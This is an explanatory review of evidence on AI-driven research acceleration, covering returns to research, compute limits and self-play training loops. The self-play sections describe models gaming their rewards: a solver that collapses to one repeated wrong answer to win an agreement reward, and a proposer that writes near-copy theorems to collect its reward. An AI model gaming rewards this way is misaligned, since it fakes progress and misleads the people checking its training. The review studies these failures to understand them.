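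Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to keep making AI systems more efficient, because anyone can measure efficiency, but they do not expect explosive progress to result. However, algorithmic efficiency is the quantity that drives the simplest economic models. If agents can find efficiency gains by testing many small changes, the loop could run for a long time on verifiable work alone. If the next large gain requires a new idea about what to try, the loop has to wait for people, and the same arithmetic that limited the 100-day project applies. AI as Normal Technology leaves open whether continued progress requires open-ended research. The answer depends partly on whether AI systems can learn to judge such research.

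### Limited does not mean slow

People who expect an explosion can accept most of these limits and still disagree about what they imply. A loop that settles into a faster exponential may be far too fast for anyone to manage. Ord describes a case in which AI makes research ten times faster and then never speeds it up again. The curve would keep its shape, with no explosion, but each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. He warns that this would be enough to create many of the dangers people associate with an explosion.

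Cunningham and colleagues write that such compression could give workers less time to move to new jobs and leave laws and regulators further behind the technology. It could also let a company turn a small technical lead over its rivals into a large gap in power, and give developers less time to put safeguards in place. These effects could occur even if the acceleration is temporary, because they depend on how much progress happens before it ends. In Burtsev's simulations, even the loop that peaked at 1.06 saved about 60 years on the way from AGI to ASI.

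Kapoor and colleagues would answer that AI's ability is only one of the things that set the pace of change. People and organisations also have to learn to use new systems, rebuild their procedures and decide what to trust, and the researchers expect this to take longer than the improvements themselves. In drug development, for example, they treat slow clinical trials as a reason to ask how testing could become faster, rather than as proof that AI will have little effect. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* makes a related argument about jobs: no milestone a company reaches in the laboratory will suddenly put everyone out of work. This reply is strongest for effects that depend on wide adoption, and weaker for those a single company could bring about with its own systems, such as a growing lead over its rivals.

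Narrow gains might also turn into broad ones. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system built to improve benchmark scores could discover algorithms that learn from far fewer examples and keep learning while in use. AI with such algorithms could pick up many kinds of work that it does badly today. The algorithms would be fairly easy to recognise, since a test can measure how many examples a system needs, but they might not be easy to find, because thousands of small changes to existing methods may never lead to them. Cunningham and colleagues do not estimate how likely this spillover is.

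## Do gains in research ability outrun rising difficulty and scarce computing power?

Whether a loop of AI researchers would speed up on a fixed stock of chips depends on three numbers multiplied together. Cunningham and colleagues write the loop gain as

loop gain = *r* × *m* × *q*.

Here *r* is the returns to research. The elasticity *m* is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI ability rises by 1%, and *q* is the percentage by which ability rises when efficiency rises by 1%. In the simple loop, *m* × *q* equals one, so whether the loop accelerates depends only on *r*.

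People who expect acceleration have to show that the product of all the factors exceeds one. Sceptics can point to a single factor small enough to prevent this, but they also have to explain why it would stay small as AI takes over more of the work.

### Returns to research

Researchers usually estimate *r* from two growth rates. When progress is steady, the Jones equation implies that λ times the growth rate of effort equals β times the growth rate of efficiency, so the returns, *r* = λ/β, equal the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort. If efficiency triples every year while effort grows 2.4-fold, *r* is log 3 / log 2.4, or about 1.25.

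Nicholas Bloom, Jones and two other economists measured the rising difficulty of research outside AI in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). According to Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, they put *r* at about 0.32 for the whole American economy, and Epoch AI's attempt to reproduce the figure gave 0.25. At 0.32, doubling productivity takes almost nine times as much research effort, and at 0.25 it takes sixteen times.

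An AI loop with returns like these would fade quickly. But returns can be high even when research gets harder. Davidson puts them at between five and seven for chip research.

In research that Epoch AI's article summarises, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho looked for evidence from software. Their best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program whose developers estimate how much each change improves its play. The researchers converted these gains into the extra computing time needed for the same improvement, and measured effort by the number of tests that developers ran on proposed changes. They estimated *r* at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is roughly a one-in-eight chance that the true value exceeds one. Tests take computer time as well as ideas, so the estimate reflects the returns to both together.

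The estimates for four other kinds of software use only the average rate of improvement over several years, and they measure research effort by the number of people who wrote relevant papers. The middle estimates all exceed one, but each relies on a single data point. Two of the four also measure the wrong kind of efficiency. They track reductions in the computation or examples needed for training, whereas extra AI labour comes from systems that need less computation to run.

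Eth and Davidson used these results in their 2025 report for Forethought and added a rough figure for algorithms of all kinds. The typical algorithm for large problems improved by 28% a year, while American programming jobs and computer science degrees grew by about 7% a year, which implies an *r* of about 4. They advise treating this figure with particular caution. Their overall guess for AI was 1 to 4, partly because they judged that efficiency figures miss some of the value of new abilities. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, also by judgement, to allow for a fixed number of chips.

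Two newer estimates use data on language models. Ho and Parker Whitfill put the returns at 1.89 in 2025, according to Tadepalli, whose own estimate from October 2026 is 1.07. Tadepalli used the prices of models that anyone can download to estimate that the computation needed for a fixed score on a set of difficult science questions fell about 3.2-fold a year. He combined this with three estimates of training efficiency to get 2.5-fold a year, then divided the logarithm of that figure by the logarithm of staff growth at leading laboratories, about 2.4-fold a year.

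| Field | Estimate of *r* | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| American economy | 0.32 | not given | Bloom and colleagues |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Epoch AI |
| Language models, cost of running | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Image recognition | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI |
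| Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | 1.6 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | not given | Epoch AI |
| Algorithms of all kinds | about 4 | not given | Forethought |

Only one of the ranges lies entirely above 1, and none lies entirely below it. Erdil and his colleagues gave the chess result the most weight because it had the best data, but a chess program is very different from a language model.

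Much of the disagreement arises because efficiency is hard to measure. With Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, *r* is about 0.5 if efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year and about 2.7 if it improves tenfold, and both rates are among the published estimates. He ran 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges, and his two conditions for lasting acceleration both held in 49% of them. The conditions never held together in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency gains, but they did in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. He warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence.

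The other condition, that AI take over new research tasks quickly enough, looks easier to meet. METR's task-length measure has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46% of that growth to better software. From the lengths of METR's 96 test tasks, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The resulting capability ratio is 3.45, well above the required 1, but the range of 0.60 to 8.22 includes values too low to meet the condition.

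### From human researchers to AI researchers

All these estimates come from a period when people did nearly all the research and the supply of chips was growing. Cunningham and colleagues apply them to AI by assuming that human work, AI work and experiments add up to a single quantity of research effort, which affects efficiency the same way whatever its source. If that assumption is wrong, the true returns could be higher or lower.

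Growth in computing power probably makes the estimates of *r* too high. Suppose efficiency triples every year, staff grow 2.4-fold and chips 3.3-fold. Counting only staff gives an *r* of 1.25. If staff and chips matter equally, research effort has grown about 2.8-fold a year, and *r* is 1.06. With a fixed stock of chips, extra AI labour would add only half as much to research effort, so the loop gain would be 0.53. The same history is therefore consistent with a loop that speeds up, at 1.25, and one that fades, at 0.53.

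Measuring research effort by headcount could also make the returns look too low. If new researchers were less able on average than those already in the field, effort grew more slowly than the number of authors, and each unit of effort achieved more than the headcounts suggest. There is also little historical evidence of what happens when a workforce grows a hundredfold in a few months.

A METR experiment that Cunningham and colleagues describe is more relevant to the loop, because it measured returns to AI labour directly. METR had agents try to speed up the training of a small language model, and compared how much progress people and agents made for the same money. A 1% speed-up by people cost roughly $2,500. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, far sooner than people's. This supports the apple-picking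 model, in which agents quickly use up the improvements within their reach. However, the agents' results came from a single run on one task, and a more capable model might level off much later.

### How much thinking can replace experiments

A high *r* is not enough if research also needs more experiments than a fixed stock of chips can run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily thinking replaces computing power. They collected 27 yearly observations of staff numbers, wages, chip rental prices and computing power for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

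Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over the decade, so they could estimate the elasticity of substitution, σ, from how far companies responded by raising computing power per employee. In symbols,

log(*K*/*H*) = constant + σ log(*w*/*p*),

where *K* is research computing power, *H* is the number of staff, *w* is the wage and *p* is the price of computing. The estimate of σ was 2.58. A loop with that value could keep accelerating on fixed chips as long as the returns to research were high enough.

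Experiments may be useful only if they are close in size to the company's largest training run, so Whitfill and Wu then replaced total computing power with the number of such experiments a company can afford. Training runs grew so quickly that the cost of one near-full-size experiment rose faster than wages, even though computing was getting cheaper. If people could easily replace experiments, companies should have shifted their spending towards people. Instead the share spent on wages fell, which suggests that people and experiments are complements. The estimate of σ was −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements.

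In both versions, therefore, companies spent a growing share on computing, but the versions differ on whether the kind of computing that research needs had become cheaper or more expensive.

The data can't settle this, because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing power. They assumed it was always one third of training computing power, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, so in their data every company had enough computing power for the same number of full-size experiments every year. They acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong.

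The first estimate also varies with the method and data used. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, the estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which would make the inputs complements, though they describe the results of their checks as similar. Using only data from 2020 onwards gave 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67.

Learning from small experiments is a way around the limit, but Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed ability to do this wouldn't change whether the loop speeds up, because the number of useful experiments would still be constant. For that number to grow on the same chips, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting full-size results from small ones.

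### Where laboratories spend their computing power

Whitfill and Wu assumed that experiments used one third as much computing power as final training runs. This conflicts with the estimate that nine tenths of OpenAI's research computing power in 2024 went to experiments, which implies a ratio of nine, or 27 times what they assumed. Part of the gap may come from different definitions of training and research. A constant error in the ratio would not affect their estimates of σ, since these depend on changes over time, but a drift in the ratio over the decade would.

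Cunningham and colleagues report similar shares for Chinese companies and for OLMo 3, a family of models whose developers publish unusually detailed records. If these shares are typical, a company that cancelled every final training run would increase its computing power for experiments by only a ninth.

Spending also gives a rough idea of how much each input contributes. If a company minimises its costs, the elasticity of research effort with respect to an input equals that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay was about a third of the cost of training models. If that third represents all the thinking in AI research, then 1% more thinking raises research effort by about 0.33%. Fully automated research on fixed chips would then need returns above 3 to speed up, and most estimates for software are lower.

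This calculation describes the start of full automation. How long any acceleration lasted after that would depend on σ.

### Improvements that need larger training runs

A fixed supply of chips could also slow progress by removing the benefit of algorithms that work best at large scale. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard reportedly fell by a factor of 22,000. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out where this often-cited improvement came from.

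Researchers trained small models with individual innovations removed and measured how much more computing power each model needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the innovations they tested cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of ten. Innovations they could assess only from other people's work added less than another factor of ten, so at small scale they could explain less than a hundredfold improvement. Combining separately measured gains would have overstated the total. In one comparison, multiplying the individual gains gave a factor of 21.7, but using all the innovations together gave 7.9.

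The researchers then trained models of several sizes to compare the Transformer, the network design that today's language models use, with the LSTM, an older design it replaced. The Transformer needed about 8 times less computing power to reach a modest standard and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gave a Transformer advantage of about 350 times. A better rule for dividing computing power between model size and the amount of training data added a factor of 3.7 at that scale. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes together account for 88% of the 3,360-fold gain the researchers could reconstruct.

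Researchers invented the Transformer in 2017, but much of the benefit arrived later, as companies bought the chips to train larger models. An estimate of *r* that credits all of it to research effort is therefore too high for a loop with fixed chips. Gundlach and colleagues also show that the measured pace of progress depends on which model is used for comparison. They describe a series of ever larger Transformers that divide their work among specialised parts, whose advantage over LSTMs grows by 63% a year while their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at a factor of two.

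Cunningham and colleagues summarise the result as efficiency gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the scale of leading models. A company that stopped buying chips would still have very large training runs, but it would no longer benefit from moving to larger ones. Its efficiency gains might therefore slow towards 1.5-fold a year. Dividing that rate by recent staff growth implies returns of about 0.5.

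The largest models in these experiments had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond the data. Better settings for the LSTMs could also have narrowed the gap. The study ends in 2023, so it leaves out later methods such as large-scale training on tasks with checkable answers. Companies also had little reason to look for algorithms suited to a fixed supply of chips, so the study is stronger evidence about how past progress happened than about how progress would have to happen in a software loop.

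### The threshold of 15%

In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues combined the available figures to see how close the loop was to sustaining itself. They took efficiency and research effort to be growing threefold a year each, which puts the returns to research, *r*, at 1.

They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. Models trained with three times as much computing power score about seven points higher, and they assumed that tripling efficiency has the same effect. They count each index point as one unit of the logarithm of ability, which makes *q* about 6.5. The loop gain then exceeds one if *m* is above 1/6.5, so each index point has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%.

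We can check this by following the loop once. Tripling efficiency adds about seven index points. With returns of one, the next tripling takes three times as much research effort, so those seven points have to triple the effort. A 15% rise per point roughly does this, though the figure is closer to 17% if the rises compound.

To find the actual rise, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, seven points raise research effort only 1.9-fold, so each tripling of efficiency takes about 1.6 times as long as the one before. The loop gain is about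 0.56.

Several assumptions could change this result. The table shows how much each index point would have to raise research productivity, and how much it actually did, if one assumption changes at a time:

| Assumption | Needed per point | Observed per point |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 15% | 9% |
| Returns to research are 1.89, the estimate for language models | 8% | 9% |
| Returns to research are 0.83, the estimate for chess | 19% | 9% |
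| The fourfold gain all came from the last 8 points | 15% | 17% |
| Engineers became twice as productive, not four times | 15% | 4% |
| Engineers' work is only a third of research effort | 15% | 3% |
| On fixed chips, efficiency adds half as much ability | 31% | 9% |

Two of these changes put the loop above the threshold. The returns would have to be about 1.8 or higher, which is within the range for language models. Timing may matter more, because an average over 16 points hides any recent rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. If AI became useful mainly towards the end of the period, the latest models could have crossed the threshold while the average stayed below it. GovAI similarly concludes from the calculation that newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

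Other corrections make the loop weaker. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high because it comes from engineers judging their own productivity. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Given the hundredfold growth at OpenAI, research effort may also be growing faster than threefold a year, which would reduce the returns. The calculation also combines a survey about Claude Mythos Preview with the score of a different model, Claude Opus 4.8.

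The calculation omits other loops that could add to the total, such as cheaper AI allowing more AI work on training methods. The result is most useful as a rough measure of the gap in early to mid-2026, since plausible errors could close the gap or make it several times larger.

Tadepalli's October estimate of 1.07 and the loop gain of 0.56 measure different things. His ratio describes the long run, when AI supplies almost all research labour and the shrinking share of tasks left to people no longer holds it back. Cunningham and colleagues estimate what an improvement in AI adds now, while people still do much of the work. Both could be right if the loop is too weak to sustain itself today but strengthens with automation. Tadepalli also leaves out computing power for experiments, so his figure could be too high even for the long run. METR's November finding that AI had caused most of a large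 acceleration at Anthropic suggests that AI's contribution has grown since the spring, but does not provide a new value for the gain per index point.

### An experiment that could decide the matter

The best evidence would come from an experiment that Cunningham and colleagues propose, in which a company gives research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Random assignment matters because companies normally expand both together and give more of both to promising projects, which makes it hard to tell their effects apart.

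Doubling each input would not be enough. Suppose that thinking and computing power have equal weight in research, and that a team gets more researchers but no more chips. The standard formula for combining inputs predicts the following increases in research effort:

| σ | Relationship | Twice the labour | Ten times the labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Substitutes | 1.46 times | 4.3 times |
| 1 | Borderline | 1.41 times | 3.2 times |
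| 0.5 | Complements | 1.33 times | 1.8 times |
| 0 | Perfect complements | No change | No change |

With twice the labour, whether labour and computing power are moderate substitutes or moderate complements changes predicted research output by only about 10%, which would be hard to detect among a few dozen teams. With ten times the labour, the predictions differ by a factor of more than two. Hiring ten times as many people would be very expensive, but a company could vary the number of AI agents instead. The experiment would then also test the kind of labour that would drive the loop.

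The company could measure λ by giving some teams more of both inputs, and β by continuing the experiment until improvements became harder to find. It could then address Gundlach and colleagues' finding by testing the winning improvements in training runs of several sizes, since an algorithm that looks unimpressive in a small test may be the most valuable at full scale.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest the much cheaper alternative of asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Managers know their own projects well, but few have seen their team's labour grow tenfold while its computing power stayed the same.

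## Do problems and data made by machines keep teaching other machines?

Even with plenty of chips and research labour, a loop would fade if its models ran out of useful things to learn. People have written most of the problems that models practise on, and in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) doubted that people could keep supplying enough good ones as models improved. That limit would disappear if models could write the problems. Since 2025, researchers have tested the idea with small but complete loops, in which a proposer writes problems, a solver learns from them and the process repeats. The models are far smaller than the leading ones, but their scores after each round show whether the gains grow, hold steady or fade.

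### One turn of the loop

In *Absolute Zero*, the problems are about short computer programs, and one language model plays both roles. A turn could go like this:

1. The proposer reads a few earlier problems and writes a different one. Suppose it writes a program that goes through a list, adds each number to a total, and halves the total, rounding down, whenever it passes 10. It also supplies the list 4, 9, 7, 2.
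2. The checker, which in this case is software that runs Python programs, runs the program and gets 8. That becomes the right answer. The checker rejects programs that crash, use unsafe functions or give a different result when it runs them again.
3. The solver sees the program and the list, but not the answer, and tries eight times. Two attempts give 8. Several others forget to halve the total and give 22.
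4. The solver earns a reward for each correct attempt. The proposer earns one minus the success rate, which is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. It earns nothing if all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail.
5. Training makes rewarded problems and correct solutions more likely, and the improved model starts the next turn.

In other problems, the solver gets a program and its output and has to find an input that produces that output, or gets some inputs and outputs and has to write the program.

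The proposer's reward pushes it towards problems at the edge of the solver's ability. If the solver succeeds with probability *p* on each of eight attempts, the proposer earns on average

(1 − *p*) − (1 − *p*)^8.

The second term is the chance that all eight attempts fail, in which case the proposer loses the whole reward. The average reward is highest, at about 0.65, when the solver succeeds roughly a quarter of the time. A problem it solves half the time earns the proposer 0.50, and one it solves a tenth of the time earns 0.47. As the solver improves, the old problems earn less, so the proposer has to find harder ones.

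### What the first loops gained

Zhao and colleagues started with a seven-billion-parameter model already trained on a lot of code. Further training raised its average score on mathematics and programming benchmarks from 40.2% to 50.4%, which was 1.8 points above the best comparable model trained on problems collected by people. Its mathematics score alone rose from 23.9% to 39.1%, although the further training used only programs, so some of the benefit carried over beyond programming.

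Larger models gained more. The model with three billion parameters improved by 5.7 points and the one with fourteen billion by 13.2. On tests similar to the practice problems, the smallest model levelled off, while the two larger ones were still improving after 200 training steps.

Most of the gain came from practice rather than better problems. In a test on a different seven-billion-parameter model, Zhao and colleagues rewarded only the solver, and the score rose from 39.8% to 45.4%. Rewarding the proposer as well raised it to 46.8%, so training the proposer added about a fifth of the total gain.

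Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, tried to do without the checker. Their proposer wrote mathematics questions, and the solver answered each one ten times. The most common answer counted as correct. The proposer earned most when exactly half of the answers agreed, and a question entered training only if between three and seven of them did. The *R-Zero* project page gives these average mathematics scores:

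| Model size | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| 8 billion parameters | 49.18 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |

The first round brought 84% of the smaller model's gain and 76% of the larger one's. When Huang and colleagues ran more rounds, performance eventually fell in every model they tried. A model with 0.6 billion parameters peaked after one round, and one with 4 billion peaked after three.

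Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, repeated the experiment with the four-billion-parameter model for ten rounds. The model's score on their tests rose from 46.17 before training to a peak of 49.10 in the third round, then fell to 34.60 by the tenth, well below where it started.

### How a loop fools itself

The solver's votes became unreliable. VentureBeat reported that 79% of the answers R-Zero chose by vote were correct in the first round, and that the share then declined. In *AERO* (2026), a different model's majority votes were right only 35% of the time by the last of five rounds. *AERO* attributes this to the questions getting harder, as a proposer is supposed to make them.

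Li and colleagues found that many of the questions were also flawed. They had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger OpenAI model, check 200 questions from each round. The share that made sense fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The rest had missing conditions, unclear definitions or contradictory assumptions.

R-Zero's filter made this worse. Only 27.6% of the questions that passed it in the fifth round were valid. This is probably because ambiguous questions, like hard ones, lead the solver to several different answers, so a filter that looks for disagreement can't distinguish the two.

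To measure how much invalid questions hurt training, Li and colleagues trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions: the original, in which 507 were invalid, and one in which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired those 507. The model scored 49.91 with the repaired set and 46.54 with the original, which was barely above its starting score. The invalid questions therefore eliminated about nine tenths of the gain the model made with the repaired set.

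Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *Survive or Collapse*, separated the effect of the filter from the effect of the reward. Their four-billion-parameter model had to predict what Python programs print. With the filter on, a program entered training only if it ran without errors and gave the same output twice. With the filter off, nearly anything could enter. The solver earned its reward either for matching the program's real output or for agreeing with its own other attempts, of which there were sixteen per problem. Pu and colleagues also repeated the runs in a very simple programming language where every program has exactly one answer. The table gives the final accuracy:

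| Solver's reward | Filter | Python | Simple language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the real output | On | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| Agreeing with its other attempts | On | 0.67 | 0.60 to 0.63 |
| Matching the real output | Off | below 0.01 | 0.50 to 0.58 |
| Agreeing with its other attempts | Off | below 0.01 | 0.18 to 0.38 |
| Before training | | 0.14 | 0.53 |

A solver rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the full reward by giving the same wrong answer sixteen times. Without the filter, the model reached that state in Python within about 200 training steps, and nothing in the reward then pushed it back towards correct answers.

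It is more surprising that the other reward failed, since it uses real outputs. Without the filter, the proposer wrote programs whose output depended on arbitrary details, such as the order in which Python stored some items. Even perfect reasoning could not predict those outputs, so the reward carried no useful information. In the simple language, where such programs can't exist, the same reward left the model close to its starting accuracy.

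Pu and colleagues conclude that the filter matters more than the reward. Their results support this for small models on tasks of this kind, but the filter uses the Python checker to determine whether each problem has a definite answer. Even the solver rewarded for agreement therefore depended on an outside source of truth.

They also tested leaky filters that let in a fixed share of the bad programs. With a 5% leak, final accuracy was 0.668, compared with 0.674 for a strict filter, but the gap between the solver's agreement with itself and its real accuracy in training had grown from 0.16 to 0.44. Accuracy was still 0.651 with a 20% leak but fell to 0.004 with a 40% leak. This collapse did not show up on a broader mix of tests, where the model with the 40% leak scored 0.329, slightly above its starting point of 0.313.

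### Model collapse

Concern about machine-made data is older than these loops. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that they had trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained the next model on text the first one wrote, and continued in the same way. Rare kinds of content disappeared first, and then the text stopped making sense. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. The researchers called this loss of variety and accuracy "model collapse".

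Sampling partly explains why models trained on other models' text lose rare subjects. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions a rare subject, and each model writes 10,000 texts for the next one to learn from. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the subject, in which case neither the next model nor any later one can learn about it.

The experiment was a severe test because each generation learned only from the one before. When Shumailov and colleagues added back a tenth of the original text at every generation, performance declined only slightly. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues compared two policies, one in which new machine-made data replace the old data and one in which all the data, including the original human data, stay in the pool.

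In a simple statistical model they could calculate the result exactly. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds a fresh random error of the same size, so after ten generations the expected squared error is ten times that of the first model. If the data accumulate, the newest batch is only 1/*n* of the pool in generation *n*, and its random error shrinks by the same factor. The squared error is then

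1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²

times that of the first model. This is 1.55 after ten generations and never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. Small language models behaved similarly in their experiments.

Keeping real data therefore prevents collapse, but it doesn't make any model better than the first one, since the error in the formula never falls below its starting value. A self-improving loop needs a way to separate good outputs from bad ones, which the checker provides in a proposer and solver loop. Chen and colleagues found in their survey that self-improvement was strongest where the checks were most reliable, as with formal proof checkers, and weakest where models only assessed themselves. They list model collapse among the failures that follow from weak checks.

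The newest loops still lose variety by repeating problems. When Li and colleagues sorted R-Zero's training questions by the mathematical task behind them, the five most common tasks made up 17% of the questions in the first round and 69% in the fifth. R-Zero penalises repetition but compares only the wording, so it treated differently worded versions of the most common task as 22 separate groups.

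Their own version of the loop, R-Quest, adds two checks. GPT-5.6-Sol first labels a set of questions as valid or invalid, and the solver trains on these labels until it can reject many bad questions itself. A copy of the original model compares each new question with eight others from the same batch, and the proposer gets no reward for the question if any of the eight is the same task. A question passes this second check 43% of the time if a tenth of the batch shares its task, and 6% of the time if three tenths do.

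R-Quest scored 51.92 after ten rounds, 17 points above R-Zero at the same stage. Removing the validity check made the score collapse in the later rounds, while removing the repetition check led to a gentler decline, with the score staying above the starting model's. The loop did not use GPT-5.6-Sol again after the labelling, but a tenth of each round's training data came from the questions that model had labelled.

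### Difficulty is not the same as value

Two problems that the solver gets right twice in eight attempts earn the proposer the same reward, even if only one of them teaches a useful skill. *CompassPlay* (2026) introduces a reward for teaching useful skills. It compares the direction in which training on a problem would move the model's parameters with the direction in which training on a small set of reference problems would move them. The reward is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite.

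The researchers tested this on the loop from *Absolute Zero*, using 32 mathematics problems with human solutions as the reference. Compared with the reward for difficulty, the new reward raised the average score from 56.9% to 58.4% in programming and from 47.7% to 50.4% in mathematics. The mathematics gain was about as large as the variation between runs. Comparing directions takes extra computing, and when both versions had used the same amount, the advantage was only 1.0 points in programming and 0.7 in mathematics. A single run that rewarded only the solver scored 48.0% in mathematics, so the reward for difficulty had not helped in that subject.

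The same researchers tried the method on proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proposer read a theorem that the solver had already proved, and wrote a new one. It earned its reward if the new proof pushed the model in the same direction as the old proof. The easiest way to do this is to write the same theorem again, and by the 75th round, 96% of the new theorems that qualified for a reward were near copies, many with only the names changed.

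The researchers then multiplied the reward by a measure of how much the new theorem differed from the old one, and copying fell below 0.5%. With this change, the solver needed only 93 rounds to prove as many of the 3,323 target theorems as it had proved in 150 rounds with the reward for difficulty, which saved 40% of the computing. After 150 rounds, it had proved 2,031 theorems, compared with 2,010 under the earlier reward. The new reward made the loop faster but only slightly increased the number of theorems proved, although each result comes from a single run.

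In *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model to turn practical planning problems into equations. Companies use mathematical software to solve such equations when they plan deliveries or staff rotas. The "solver" in the title is this software, not the AI role. The proposer writes a story about a planning problem, the matching equations and the code to solve them. An optimisation program called Gurobi then solves the equations to get the right answer. The AI solver sees only the story.

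The system drops problems that every attempt solves or that none does, and limits how many can have the same structure. It draws half of its practice from problems that the solver gets right at most a quarter of the time. The proposer's reward depends on whether the problem has a valid solution, whether the proposer's own code finds it, and whether the parts of the problem depend on one another in a way that takes real reasoning. The reward doesn't depend on the solver's failures.

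After 15 rounds, the model averaged 81.6% on six benchmarks, close to the 83.9% of a model trained on 50,000 examples from experts and a stronger AI. With an untrained proposer, it reached only 75.1%. Training the proposer added 6.5 points, compared with 1.4 in *Absolute Zero*, which suggests that this training helps more when the reward describes what makes a problem useful. The two studies also used different tasks and models, so the reward may not explain the whole difference.

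Gurobi can check whether the equations have a solution, but not whether they match the story. If they don't match, a solver that reads the story correctly gets the wrong answer. Dropping unsolved problems probably removes many of these cases.

### Where new knowledge could come from

A loop without outside data can use only what the model already contains, but it can still improve. In Go, for example, the rules determine the best move in every position, but knowing the rules doesn't make anyone a strong player. DeepMind's AlphaZero became superhuman at Go by playing against itself, with the rules deciding who won.

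Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, use a measure of how much a particular model can learn from a particular set of data. It compares how well the model predicts each piece of text before and after training:

Σ [log 1/*P*ᵢ(*Z*ᵢ) − log 1/*P*_M(*Z*ᵢ)]

Here *Z*ᵢ is the *i*th piece of text, *P*ᵢ is the probability the model gives it just before training on it, and *P*_M is the probability the model gives it after all the training. With logarithms in base two, the terms are in bits. If a pattern takes 10 bits to encode at first and 4 bits later, the model has learned 6 bits. A familiar fact that takes 1 bit both times adds nothing, and neither does random noise that takes 10 bits both times, unless the model memorises it. Useful practice problems contain patterns the model can learn but hasn't learned yet,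 so the problems have to change as the model learns.

Liu and colleagues applied the measure to a loop like the one in *Absolute Zero* and found that the learnable information in the problems swung up and down from round to round instead of rising. They argue that improvement lasts only if the proposer and checker improve along with the solver, the model grows or gets more time to think, and the system looks for information outside itself.

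Their experiments diagnose the problem, but none tests the remedy by running a loop with all three additions. The measure is also new, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that data can contain a lot of learnable structure that is useless for the task. When they gave the same data to larger and larger models, the measured information first rose and then fell, which they attribute to large models memorising the data.

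### What the lasting loops had in common

The loops that kept their gains all used a source of truth outside the solver: a program that ran code in *Absolute Zero*, Lean in the theorem experiments, Gurobi in the planning problems and a stronger model's labels in R-Quest. The source doesn't have to supply much. In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025), a small set of human-labelled examples guided the proposer and was added to the solver's training data, and an eight-billion-parameter model scored 3.0 points higher than with R-Zero. A model's own labels can also improve for a while if it doesn't have to invent the questions. When a model labelled problems from an existing pool in *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), the share of correct labels rose over three rounds.

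For many kinds of work, no program can check the answers, so the loop would have to rely on another AI model to judge them.

A lasting loop also needs a filter that keeps bad problems out of training, but the filter can't create good ones. Even in the stable runs by Pu and colleagues, learning was fast for about 160 steps, slowed while the solver reused old problems, and then stalled. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's new problems qualified for training. Letting more bad problems through the filter didn't help, because too few problems were at the right difficulty. Pu and colleagues suggest occasionally adding problems from outside the loop.

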